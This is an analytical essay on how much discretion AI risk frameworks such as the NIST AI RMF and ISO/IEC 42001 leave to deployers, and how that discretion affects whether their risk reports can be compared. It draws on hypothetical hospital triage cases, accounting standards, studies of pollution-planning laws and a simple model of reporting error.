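# How much discretion AI risk frameworks can give deployers before their reports stop being comparable

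## What may a deployer change, and what must stay comparable?

An AI risk framework sets out how an organisation should identify, measure, treat and report the risks of its AI systems. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies write these frameworks. Some address only developers, the organisations that build AI systems. Others also address deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own work, such as a bank that screens loan applications with a model it bought or a hospital that sorts patients with one. Almost every framework leaves some decisions to the organisation that applies it, and these decisions make up the organisation's discretion.

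A model that sorts patients and a model that sorts job applicants can harm people in different ways, and one list of tests and safeguards would suit neither well. So a deployer tailors a framework by dropping some requirements, replacing or adding others, and filling in values that the text leaves blank. The aim is to match measures and safeguards to the risks of the particular use. But tailoring makes comparison harder for people outside the organisation, who may want to know which of two deployers runs the greater risk and have only two tailored reports to go on.

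### Two hospitals and one triage model

Suppose a large city hospital, Alder, and a small rural one, Birch, buy the same triage model, which scores patients arriving at the emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor. Both adopt the same risk framework, under which they report each year how often the model misses a seriously ill patient.

Alder has an intensive care unit, so its safety team counts the patients whom the model scored as non-urgent but who were admitted to intensive care within a day. It finds 40 among 20,000 patients, or 2 per 1,000. Birch has no intensive care unit and sends its sickest patients to a bigger hospital, so it counts the incident forms on which its nurses blamed the model. It finds 2 forms for 5,000 patients, or 0.4 per 1,000.

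Two honest reports can rank the hospitals the wrong way round when each hospital picks a measure that makes sense on its own site. The published figures make Birch's use of the model look five times as safe as Alder's. But suppose somebody phones the bigger hospital and learns that 15 of Birch's low-scored patients went into intensive care there within a day. That makes 3 per 1,000, which is 50% higher than Alder's rate.

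### Comparability is not uniformity

Accountants have argued over this kind of problem for decades and have defined its terms carefully. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes accounting rules for companies in much of the world. Its Conceptual Framework, which explains the ideas behind those rules, defines comparability as the quality that "enables users to identify and understand similarities in, and differences among, items". It adds that a comparison needs at least two items. A deployer can make its own report accurate and complete, but it cannot make the report comparable alone, because comparability also depends on other reports.

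The Board calls using the same method consistency and treats it as a means to comparability, though people often take the two to be the same. It also distinguishes comparability from uniformity: "like things must look alike and different things must look different". On this view, making different things look alike undermines comparability just as much as the reverse.

Requiring every deployer to use the same method can also make reports less comparable. Suppose a regulator told both hospitals to count the low-scored patients who entered their own intensive care unit within a day. Alder would still report 2 per 1,000, but Birch would report zero because it has no intensive care unit. A better rule would define the outcome as entering intensive care at any hospital within a day, and let each deployer work out how to count the patients who did.

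| How the hospitals count missed patients | Alder, per 1,000 | Birch, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each by its own method | 2 | 0.4 |
| Both by admissions to their own intensive care unit | 2 | 0 |
| Both by admissions to any intensive care unit | 2 | 3 |

Birch and Alder need different procedures to produce comparable figures for the last row. Birch has to get records from another hospital, while Alder can mostly rely on its own files if its patients rarely go elsewhere.

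However, the IASB says that permitting alternative methods for the same economic event diminishes comparability, even though it accepts that there can be several faithful ways to represent that event. The test is whether a difference in method reflects a difference in the things measured. Birch's lack of an intensive care unit is a real difference. If Alder and a similar hospital across town counted missed patients in two different ways, no difference between the hospitals would explain the resulting gap in their figures. An outsider will often struggle to tell the two situations apart, since the deployer knows its own conditions best and usually gains from a low number.

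The Board also ranks the qualities it wants in financial information. Above all, the information must be relevant to a decision and faithfully represent what it claims to represent. Comparability belongs to a second group, along with verifiability, timeliness and understandability, which make good information more useful but cannot make up for a lack of relevance or faithfulness. When two methods are equally relevant and faithful, comparability can be the reason to choose one. The Board will sometimes accept less comparability for the sake of relevance, and it notes that suitable disclosures can make up for part of the loss.

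Applied to AI risk, that ranking would put fit ahead of comparability whenever the two conflict. The IFRS Foundation has set some precedent for using accounting concepts outside the accounts. Its standard on sustainability disclosures, IFRS S1, applies the same qualities to matters such as climate risk. But it does so because those disclosures form part of a company's financial reports, which a hospital's report on its triage model usually does not.

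A more serious difficulty is that the ranking presupposes some way of telling which method is more faithful. The IASB can rely on verifiability, meaning that knowledgeable and independent observers could broadly agree that a figure represents what it is supposed to represent. For AI, that agreement is often missing. In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the main US framework for AI risk, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concedes that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk across different uses. Where nobody can show that one measure is better than another, a deployer can always argue that its own measure is more relevant to its situation, and an outsider can hardly ever rebut this. Accounting's definition of comparability works well for AI, but its order of priorities is less suitable, at least until measurement improves.

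### Who compares, and for what

The IASB justifies comparability by pointing to the decisions readers face. Investors decide whether to hold or sell a share, or choose between companies, and a figure they cannot compare with others helps little with either decision. Readers of AI risk reports face similar choices, but they do not all need the same thing from the figures.

Regulators oversee more deployers than they have staff, so they need to rank deployers at least roughly. This is true of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. Its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) covers banks' use of AI in activities including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", which Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*,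 traces to an executive order of September 2026. It includes a method for sorting uses into risk tiers, but the OCC labels both the method and the tiers "illustrative", which suggests an example to work from rather than a fixed scale.

An insurer needs more than a ranking of hospitals because it has to set a price. If it expects each missed patient to cost it $100,000, it would predict claims of $200,000 a year from the incident forms at Birch and $1.5 million from the bigger hospital's count. An error in the scale of a risk figure makes the premium wrong, even if the hospitals are ranked correctly.

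A third hospital considering the triage model wants to know how it would perform on its own patients. If that hospital is rural, a report that Birch tailored to rural conditions may be more useful to it than a uniform figure averaged over cities. For readers, this is the best argument for discretion, but it depends on the buyer knowing which hospitals resemble its own and how each of them counted.

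Patients, job applicants and borrowers are the least able to get information beyond what is in the report. They may want to choose another hospital, contest a decision or press a politician for a stricter rule. A regulator that doubts Birch's figure can demand the records, and an insurer can refuse cover until it sees them. A patient in an ambulance can do neither, so she can compare only what the report makes comparable.

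Executives also compare risks within a single organisation. In *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October bulletin about draft guidance on technology risk, NIST proposes to aggregate and normalise information from cybersecurity, privacy, AI and other fields. Technology risks would be expressed in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against other risks and divide money sensibly. This kind of comparability is worthwhile, but an organisation can achieve it with any single in-house method. A deployer could rank all its own systems perfectly and still leave outsiders unable to compare one of them with a system anywhere else.

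The same problem arises when readers compare one deployer's reports over time. The IASB wants readers to be able to compare a company with its own past, but they can't do this for a hospital that changes its definition of a missed patient every year.

### Five places where a framework can leave a choice

"Flexibility" in a framework can mean quite different things, depending on where it sits. A framework can leave a choice at five points:

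1. Scope: does the framework cover this system at all?
2. Classification: how risky is the system?
3. Method: how does the deployer measure the risk?
4. Treatment: which safeguards apply, and how much risk will the deployer tolerate?
5. Disclosure: what does the deployer publish?

A single word can determine which systems a framework covers. Suppose the hospitals' framework covers software that "decides" which patients a doctor sees first. At Birch, a nurse reviews every score and may overrule it, so the hospital's lawyer could argue that the nurse decides and the model's score is only advice. Whether that reading is fair depends on how often nurses overrule the score, which the hospital might learn only by measuring it.

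Classification sorts the covered systems, usually into a few levels with heavier or lighter duties. One hospital may class the model as high-risk because a missed patient can die. Another may class the same model as moderate-risk because a doctor sees every patient within four hours anyway. Both classifications may be right for the emergency departments they cover.

NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, so a deployer choosing a method must specify the event, the period, the group of people and a scale of severity. The deployer must also choose a denominator. If the model scored 8,000 of Alder's 20,000 patients as non-urgent, the same 40 missed patients amount to 2 per 1,000 of all patients or 5 per 1,000 of those scored non-urgent. Both figures are defensible, so a hospital that wants to look good can report the lower one.

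Treatment includes choosing safeguards and setting a tolerance, the level of risk at which the deployer would stop, but reports tend not to separate the two. As a safeguard, Alder might have a nurse recheck every low-scored patient after half an hour, while Birch relies on patients to complain. If Alder would switch the model off at 3 missed patients per 1,000 and Birch at 10, both can truthfully report a year "within tolerance" even if Birch missed patients at a higher rate.

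Last, the hospital decides what to disclose. It may publish the rate and the method behind it, the rate alone, only a statement that the model met internal targets, or nothing.

The order matters because an early choice can hide all the later ones. Suppose 100 hospitals use the triage model. Forty decide that the framework does not cover it. Thirty more class it as low-risk, and the framework requires measurement only for high-risk systems. The remaining thirty measure the risk, and ten of them publish. A reader sees ten reports and cannot tell why the other ninety hospitals published nothing. Some had a sound argument about scope, while others measured the risk and disliked the result.

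If a standards body specified the method exactly, the ten reports would be easier to compare with each other, but the other ninety hospitals would still report nothing. If hospitals with bad figures are also the most likely to find reasons for leaving early, the ten reports will make the model look safer than it is, and the better method will make that impression somewhat more credible. Most debate about AI measurement concerns the third of the five choices, the method, but the first two may well mislead outsiders more.

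This concern also applies to existing laws. New York City's law on automated hiring tools largely leaves employers to decide whether their tools are covered, and the EU AI Act lets some providers conclude that a system on its high-risk list is not high-risk.

In practice, organisations revisit the five choices and make them out of order. A bad measurement can lead a deployer to reclassify a system, which corrects some early mistakes. But this cannot correct a mistaken decision to rule a system out of scope, because the deployer then has no duty to measure the system and may never discover the problem. Outsiders can see that decision only if the deployer has to record it somewhere they can look.

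### How much the NIST framework leaves open

The best-known AI risk framework in the United States deliberately leaves choices open at all five points. NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It worked on the text for 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page of its AI resource centre. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and "use-case agnostic", meaning it is not specific to any industry or application.

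The framework's core has four functions. An organisation uses "govern" to set up the policies, responsibilities and habits that the rest of the work depends on, and "map" to establish what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. It uses "measure" to test and track those risks, and "manage" to decide which of them to treat, and how. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, which describe outcomes. Governing applies across the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to one system at one stage of its life.

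This gives Alder and Birch a shared vocabulary and a sensible order of work, but not a shared definition of a missed patient. In its chapter on framing risk, NIST warns that a developer's risk metrics may not align with the deployer's, and that the developer may not disclose them. The vendor of the triage model might, for example, report accuracy on old patient records, which neither hospital could convert into missed patients per 1,000. NIST adds that laboratory results may differ from risks in operation, that deployers may not see how their use creates risks the developer never considered, and that people can oversimplify or game a measure.

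NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. It expects organisations to follow existing limits set by law, their sector or their profession. Where no such guidelines exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. However, NIST wants development and deployment to stop safely where severe harm is occurring or imminent, or where catastrophic risks are present. It does not quantify "severe", and below that level each organisation decides which of its risks are the highest and deserve the most thorough treatment.

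Deployers can tailor the framework through profiles. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes several kinds. A use-case profile applies the framework's functions to one setting, such as hiring or fair housing, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A current profile records how an organisation manages AI now, and a target profile records the outcomes it wants to reach. Cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies or services that many industries share, such as large language models or cloud services. NIST does not prescribe a template for any of these profiles, to allow flexibility in implementation.

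Pairing current and target profiles works well as a management tool, because the organisation can compare the two, find the gaps and plan how to close them. It is clearly flawed as a report to outsiders, because the same organisation writes both profiles. If Alder reports that it has closed 60% of its gaps and Birch reports 90%, the likeliest explanation could be that Birch set an easier target. NIST suggests that its approach lets users compare their practices with those of others, but without a common template, each pair of users must first work out which parts of their profiles correspond.

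A shared use-case profile could fill this gap. If hospitals agreed on one for triage, with one definition of a missed patient, Alder and Birch could tailor their safeguards as they liked and still report figures on the same basis. *Understanding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management* (Schwartz, Casovan and Shankar) noted soon after the framework's launch that it gives no guidance for particular uses, sectors or sizes of organisation, and that NIST expected the wider community to write most of the profiles. More than two years later, a fact sheet (NIST, 2025) still invited organisations to develop them, again with hiring as the example.

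This discretion is reasonable given NIST's aim of helping organisations manage risk and its statutory mandate to produce a voluntary resource. A rigid reporting form might have driven away many of the organisations it hoped to reach. The problem arises when a buyer or regulator treats a deployer's claim that it "follows the NIST framework" as information about its level of risk, because two deployers can both truthfully make that claim while differing on all five choices.

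NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, but the revision has not yet changed how much discretion deployers have. No draft appears to be public as of early December 2026. The clearest instruction on record is in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not affect who sets risk tolerance or whether profiles follow a template. If anything, they would widen discretion slightly, because a deployer could ignore misinformation without omitting a topic in the common text.

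A separate NIST project could narrow deployers' discretion. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, which is meant to steer operators "towards specific risk management practices to consider". Outsiders could check whether operators follow specific practices, but "to consider" leaves operators to decide whether to adopt them.

### The statement of applicability

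The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 handles the same problem with one extra document. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 under the title *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation governs its AI, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, whatever its size. It lets each organisation match the level of control to each use and avoids specific guidance on management processes.

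The difference from NIST's approach is Annex A, a common list of safeguards, or controls. Konfirmity, a company that sells compliance services, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. The first ones cover an organisation's AI policy and its internal roles. No organisation has to adopt the whole list. It assesses its risks and chooses controls to treat them, which may include some it devises itself. Then it checks its choice against Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything relevant. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and gives its reasons for leaving out any Annex A controls.

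Suppose both hospitals produce such a statement. Birch leaves out the controls on data for building AI systems, stating that it builds none. Alder keeps them because its own staff retrain the triage model each year on local records. A reader can compare the two statements control by control and trace this difference to what the hospitals do. If Birch's reason were poor, or if it were retraining the model without saying so, an auditor would have a specific claim to check. A profile in a format the deployer designed itself may not record what was left out or why.

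The trace covers only one and a half of the five choices. A statement of applicability shows which safeguards a deployer has selected, which is half of treatment. It need not show how much risk the deployer tolerates, and a control that both hospitals list may be a weekly review at one and an annual form at the other. The organisation still decides classification and method in its own risk assessment. It also decides much of the scope, because the standard has it set the boundaries of its management system. A hospital could hold a valid certificate that covers its radiology department but not its triage model, so a careful reader has to check the scope before the list of controls.

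Of the deployer's choices, the statement helps most with disclosure, because ISO and IEC specify what it must contain. However, the organisation largely decides whether outsiders see it. The software company SAP has a public page for its statement, which it describes as an outline of the controls and policies in its AI management system, benchmarked against Annex A. A buyer comparing SAP with a competitor also needs the competitor's statement, and may have to ask for it.

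Frameworks also differ in their starting point. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation first works out which controls it needs, then checks the common list for any it has missed. Government security baselines apply the common set from the outset, and the organisation has to justify each control it drops.

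## What does adapting a framework to local use gain?

The case for letting deployers depart from a common list of safeguards rests on the claims that different uses, such as triage and hiring, carry different risks, and that deployers know things about their own use that framework writers do not. The first claim justifies having different lists for different uses, but only the second justifies letting deployers write the lists themselves.

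### One language model, two jobs

Suppose an advertising agency and a city hospital called Alder license the same language model. The agency uses it to draft advertisements, and Alder to summarise patients' records for the doctors on the next shift. Each produces 600 texts a week, and a regulator requires both to apply the same four controls.

| Control on the fixed list | Effect on advertisements | Effect on patient summaries |
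|---|---|---|
| A person reads every text for two minutes | Takes up time on 580 drafts that the agency will never publish | Leaves too little time to check the summary against the record |
| Software strips names, dates and other personal details from the input | Changes almost nothing | Hides when a patient started taking a drug |
| A filter deletes medical claims from the output | Stops an advertisement from promising that a vitamin cures colds | Deletes diagnoses and doses |
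| Staff test the model every month for offensive language | Protects the agency's clients | Rarely finds anything |

The reading rule wastes the agency's time, and two of the other controls make the hospital's summaries worse. The list also has no control for the most dangerous error, a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. Such a summary reads well, so someone who checks it for two minutes without the record will let it through.

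When each organisation writes its own list, the agency reads only the 20 advertisements it publishes each week, spending 15 minutes checking the claims in each. It keeps the filter and the language test. Alder drops the filter, leaves the personal details in and runs the model on its own secure servers. A nurse spends three and a half minutes on each summary, comparing allergies, drugs and doses with the record. Under the fixed list, reading took each organisation 20 hours a week. It now takes the agency 5 hours and the hospital 35. The total is still 40 hours, but 15 of them have moved from the agency to the hospital, where a mistake could kill someone.

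However, the regulator could have written the lists for both advertisements and patient summaries itself. NIST's use-case profiles exist for roughly this purpose. Leaving the list to Alder is justified only if it should reflect something about Alder that a regulator could not easily know. Suppose the hospital changed its record system a few years ago and keeps older allergy notes as scanned images, which its software does not pass to the model. A nurse who looks only at the typed record will miss those allergies too. Unlike a national committee, Alder's pharmacists know about the scans.

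### Why regulators let factories write their own plans

Regulators of food and chemical plants had to deal with this kind of knowledge long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe three ways to regulate a firm. A regulator can prescribe equipment or methods, set a result and let the firm choose how to reach it, or make the firm study its own risks and write a plan to control them. They call the third approach management-based regulation.

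American meat and poultry processors work under a rule of this last kind, which the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. A processor draws a flow chart of each step the food goes through in the plant and identifies the hazards at each one. It picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also decides how often to check the limit and what to do when a batch fails. Inspectors can read the plan and the records, but the processor needs no approval before it starts.

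According to Coglianese and Lazer, rules that prescribe methods work well when firms are similar and their technology is stable, and rules that set required results work well when the regulator can measure those results cheaply. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for requiring plans. Food is a good example because inspectors cannot see bacteria, some meat has to ship before the laboratory results come back, and firms differ a great deal. The US Food and Drug Administration observed that even among makers of fruit juice, "no two processors use the same source of incoming materials".

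When firms differ this much, requiring the same technology everywhere can cost more than it is worth at one plant and do too little at another. A uniform target has a similar flaw because it holds every firm to the same level, regardless of what each must spend to reach it.

AI deployment looks like a strong candidate for the same treatment. Its uses range from advertisements to triage, the models change every few months, and the risks are hard to measure. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), Harvard researchers with a grant from the agency described a model suggesting that management-based rules are more likely to be worth their cost when there is some uncertainty about the size of the risk, as there also is with AI.

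But the knowledge that makes a firm's plan valuable also lets the firm hide hazards. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm may see little benefit in listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially one that would be expensive to fix. Alder could use what it knows about the scanned notes to improve its allergy check, or it could keep quiet about them. Some firms also plan badly. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them, in 42 cases because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

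### Do the plans change anything?

After the meat rule took effect, salmonella became roughly 10 to 60% less common in the products that the department sampled. Coglianese and Lazer warn that figures like this do not control for other changes at the same time. For example, Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and partly credited the law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999. But many New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average.

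Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, had a better comparison. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, so Bennear could compare changes at plants under these laws with changes at plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Releases fell more at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This is quite impressive given how little some of the laws demanded. Massachusetts, for example, required a state-authorised planner to certify each plan but did not require the plant to carry it out.

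The size of the effect is harder to judge. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash draw on an early version of Bennear's study to report that plants under the laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. They give no baseline, so we can't tell whether this was a large share of what a typical plant released.

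Bui and Kapon's *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut a plant's average annual releases by 11 to 15%. These programmes also included technical advice, grants, awards and filing fees, so the reduction cannot all be attributed to planning. The reductions were larger when information from other states' programmes reached a plant, and this information spread mainly within industries rather than between neighbours. This is some evidence against the view that the knowledge a plant needs is purely local, since others in the same industry already had part of it.

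Neither estimate shows how long the effect of a plan lasts. A plant's first plan may achieve all the cheap savings and its fifth may produce no savings, and an average over many years would hide this.

States also chose whether to pass planning laws, and the ones that did may have differed in other ways. Kraft, Abel and Stephan, in a paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), compared states by how many plants reduced their releases for each plant that increased them. The strongest influence they found was membership in conservation groups. If states with many such members were also more likely to pass planning laws, local pressure may account for some of the laws' apparent effect.

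Results from similar schemes are mixed. Coglianese and Nash looked at four studies, including Bennear's, and concluded that the effects ranged from clearly positive to nonexistent. In one voluntary programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements came before the programme began. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese describe the gains from flexible rules in general as "marginal and at times only potential".

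### The plants reported their own releases

Both estimates of the effect on pollution rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants report their own releases. Many plants submit estimates instead of measurements, and companies estimate in different ways. A plant that wanted its plan to look effective could have chosen a method that gave lower figures.

Even accurate reports can mislead, because a plant has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a set amount in a year. For some uses the threshold is 10,000 pounds. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds of it. The next year it cuts both by 5%, to 9,975 and 1,900 pounds. It no longer has to report, so anyone who reads the missing entry as zero will think releases fell by 100% instead of 5%.

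*What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates that, in the worst case, up to 40% of the reported fall in chemical releases in Massachusetts may have come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold. Plants there also report how much of each chemical they use, and the form has an optional question about why they stopped reporting a chemical.

It does not overturn Bennear's earlier result, because the federal thresholds applied in every state. They would exaggerate the effect of planning only if plants with a plan fell below them more often than other plants did, which is rather likely when the plan is to use fewer toxic chemicals. Bui and Kapon add another reason for caution, which is that plants' recorded releases changed in response to filing fees and non-reporting penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

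The planning laws probably made plants somewhat cleaner, though the raw figures overstate the improvement. It is less certain that AI deployers would respond the same way, because their errors can be harder to measure than a drum of solvent, which a plant manager can weigh. A hospital may not know how many allergies its summaries leave out until it designs a way to look for them.

### Do tailored AI evaluations predict failures better?

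Deployers can design evaluations around their own use to look for such failures. The usual alternative is a general benchmark, a standard set of tasks that anyone can use to score a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how AI systems behave in the real world. It cites a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. One cause is that many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer correctly by taking shortcuts.

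Averages are another cause. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes how a good average score can mask failures among minority groups, novice users or unfamiliar settings. Suppose a model summarises 99% of typed records correctly but only 80% of records with scanned notes. If one record in 20 has scanned notes, its average is still about 98%. The model would do far worse at a hospital where most records have scanned notes, and the average would not show this.

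*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to fit evaluations to a deployment. The method starts with the people who have a stake in the system and turns their loose views about what matters into explicit definitions of measurable properties, behaviours and outcomes. Alder's doctors, for example, might say they want summaries they can trust. After some discussion, this could become "no missing allergies, no wrong doses, and the latest test results at the top".

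*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) widens the evaluation to the whole deployed system, which it treats as a combination of models, prompts, templates, language paths and human review. A fault in any of these could cause a failure. At Alder, the fault could lie in the software that leaves out the scans, even if the model perfectly summarises everything it receives.

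Even if general benchmarks predict failures badly, tailored evaluations may not predict them better. A deployer tests for the failures it has thought of, and if nobody at Alder remembers the scans, its own evaluation will miss them too. To settle the matter, a group of hospitals could each score several models on a general benchmark and on their own evaluation, try all the models under supervision for six months, and count the errors. The better test would be the one that ranked the models closer to their order by error count. The 2026 proposals don't make this comparison. Holmes and colleagues describe a process for designing evaluations, and the work on public-space agents is about whether an organisation can keep finding and repairing failures. It is therefore plausible that tailored evaluations predict failures better, but this claim has much less support than the claim that general benchmarks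 predict them badly.

### A safer hospital can have a worse report

Even if tailored evaluations did much better in that comparison, the result would show only that each hospital could choose a better model for itself. Patients still could not compare Alder's score on its own test with Birch's score on a different one. Evidence that tailoring improves an organisation's internal safeguards is therefore not evidence that it gives outsiders better information.

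Massachusetts plants became cleaner, but their neighbours learned little from their plans because the state treated the plans as proprietary and did not make them public. The best evidence for locally written plans also depends on uniform reporting, because Bennear could not have detected the improvement if plants in different states had not reported to the same federal inventory.

Even with a common inventory, the reporting threshold alone could make comparisons between plants unreliable, without anyone choosing a different way to measure. Bennear's 2008 study sorted Massachusetts plants into four equal groups by their reported releases and found that up to 45% of these rankings could be wrong, compared with 75% if the plants were sorted at random.

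A tailored evaluation can help outsiders if the deployer also publishes the conditions under which it holds. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats these conditions as part of the claim. Tests of a self-driving car, for example, support conclusions only about the kinds of roads, weather and traffic in which it drove. If Alder reports that its summaries omit 3 allergies in 1,000 and that it tested only typed records, a patient with older notes knows that the figure may not apply to her. This benefit comes more from disclosure than from discretion, since Alder could have stated the same limit after running a regulator's test. Accounting researchers have studied more directly whether outsiders benefit from discretion, by testing whether companies' earnings are more informative under principles-based standards.

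Better safeguards can also make a hospital look worse. Suppose Alder's doctors noticed one missing allergy a month before the hospital introduced the nurse's check. The nurses now find nine a month and correct them before any doctor reads the summary. If hospitals report how many omissions they find, Alder's figure rises from one to nine, while a hospital that never checks its summaries can keep reporting one.

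## When does discretion do more harm than good to comparison?

Birch undercounted its missed patients when it used a uniform rule that did not fit it, and also when it used its own method. More discretion reduces errors from ill-fitting rules but adds errors from deployers' own methods, so it does more harm than good to comparison when the errors it adds are larger than the ones it removes.

A small model can make this trade-off exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

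### A model with two sources of error

Suppose many hospitals use the same triage model but miss patients at different rates. Each hospital reports its true rate plus an error. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and we scale the rates so that the true rates have a variance of 1. The noise, N, is the variance of the errors on that scale. If N is 1, the errors are as spread out as the true rates.

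The framework allows a level of discretion, d, between 0 and 1. At 0 the regulator fixes the whole method, and at 1 the hospital chooses it. In between, the report is a blend, with a share d coming from the hospital's own method and the rest from the uniform one. The uniform method's errors have variance a, which measures its misfit. The errors of the hospitals' own methods have variance c. They arise because hospitals measure in different ways, and because some flatter their figures more than others do. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the noise in the blended reports is

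N(d) = a(1 − d)² + cd²

The best level of discretion is where this curve stops falling and starts to rise. Its slope there is zero, so −2a(1 − d) + 2cd = 0, which gives

d* = a / (a + c)

The point of collapse is where the noise climbs back to a, its level with no discretion. Setting N(d) equal to a gives d = 0 and

d = 2a / (a + c)

This is exactly twice the best level. Beyond it, tailored reports rank hospitals less accurately than uniform reports would. If c is no larger than a, the formula gives 1 or more, and even full discretion is no worse than none. Discretion can therefore do more harm than good only when the hospitals' own methods are noisier than the uniform method.

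### How many pairs come out in the right order?

Somebody choosing between two hospitals wants to know how often the one with the higher reported rate is really the riskier one. This depends on R = 1/(1 + N), the share of the variation in reports that reflects real differences in risk. If the true risks and the errors both follow bell curves, the share of pairs that the reports rank correctly is

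1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π

The formula comes from Kendall's tau, which *The Climate Extended Risk Model (CERM)* (2021) defines as the probability that two rankings agree on a pair minus the probability that they disagree. For bell curves, tau equals (2/π) times the arcsine of the correlation, a relation that *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) credits to Greiner (1909). Here, the correlation between true and reported risk is √R, and the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2.

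Suppose a is 1, so that the uniform method's errors vary as much as the true risks. With no discretion, the reports then rank 75% of pairs correctly, halfway between chance and a perfect ranking. The effect of discretion depends on how well the hospitals' own methods are checked. Suppose c is 0.25 with strong checks and 4 with weak ones.

| Level of discretion | Pairs ranked correctly, strong checks | Pairs ranked correctly, weak checks |
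|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 77% (best) |
| 0.4 | 82% | 75% (collapse) |
| 0.8 | 87% (best) | 68% |
| 1 | 85% | 65% |

With strong checks, hospitals can decide most of the method themselves, and letting them decide all of it lowers the result by only two points. If checks are weak, discretion can raise the result by at most two points but can lower it by ten. A regulator who thought strong and weak checks equally likely would get the best average, just under 79%, by setting the level of discretion at about 0.4.

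The model lets a report blend the regulator's method with the hospital's own, and unrelated errors partly cancel in the blend, so allowing a little of both discretion and uniformity always beats having only one. If hospitals had to use one method or the other, the best rule would be either no discretion or complete discretion, depending on whether a or c was larger. Errors also cancel less when both methods share them. For example, a patient who is sent home and dies there would not appear in the intensive care records, and probably not on an incident form either.

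### What shading does to a ranking

Part of c comes from strategic under-reporting, or shading, which means reporting less risk than one has reason to believe exists in order to benefit from the lower figure. Whether shading spoils a ranking depends on how it varies between hospitals.

If hospitals Alder and Birch have true rates of 2 and 3 per 1,000 and both subtract 1, they report 1 and 2, and Birch still correctly appears riskier. That is enough for a regulator that only needs a ranking, but an insurer using the reported rates would expect half of Alder's true claims.

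If only Birch shades its figure, subtracting 1.5, it reports 1.5 and looks safer than Alder. A reader who knew this could add the 1.5 back, but readers rarely know how much a hospital has to gain from a low figure. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues explain this point with a model of company earnings that Fischer and Verrecchia published in 2000. When investors don't know a manager's incentives precisely, they cannot remove the bias from the manager's report, so the bias acts as noise. Uneven shading unrelated to a hospital's true risk therefore belongs in c. This also suggests that requiring deployers to disclose any bonus, discount or contract that depends on the figure would be an easy partial remedy.

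Shading that grows with true risk can narrow the gaps between hospitals' reports. If every hospital reports half its true rate, Alder reports 1 and Birch 1.5. The order is still right, but the gap has halved, so measurement error can more easily reverse the order. When hospitals hide a share k of their risk, R becomes (1 − k)²/((1 − k)² + N). With strong checks and full discretion, hiding half the risk lowers the share of correctly ranked pairs from 85% to 75%, which cancels the entire gain from discretion. If each extra missed patient led a hospital to hide more than one, the reports would tend to rank hospitals in reverse order.

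This pattern is plausible wherever duties increase with risk. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based rules give firms a reason to minimise their formal exposure instead of their actual impact, and a firm whose system would fall in the strictest tier could avoid the most duties this way.

### Discretion can suit insiders better than outsiders

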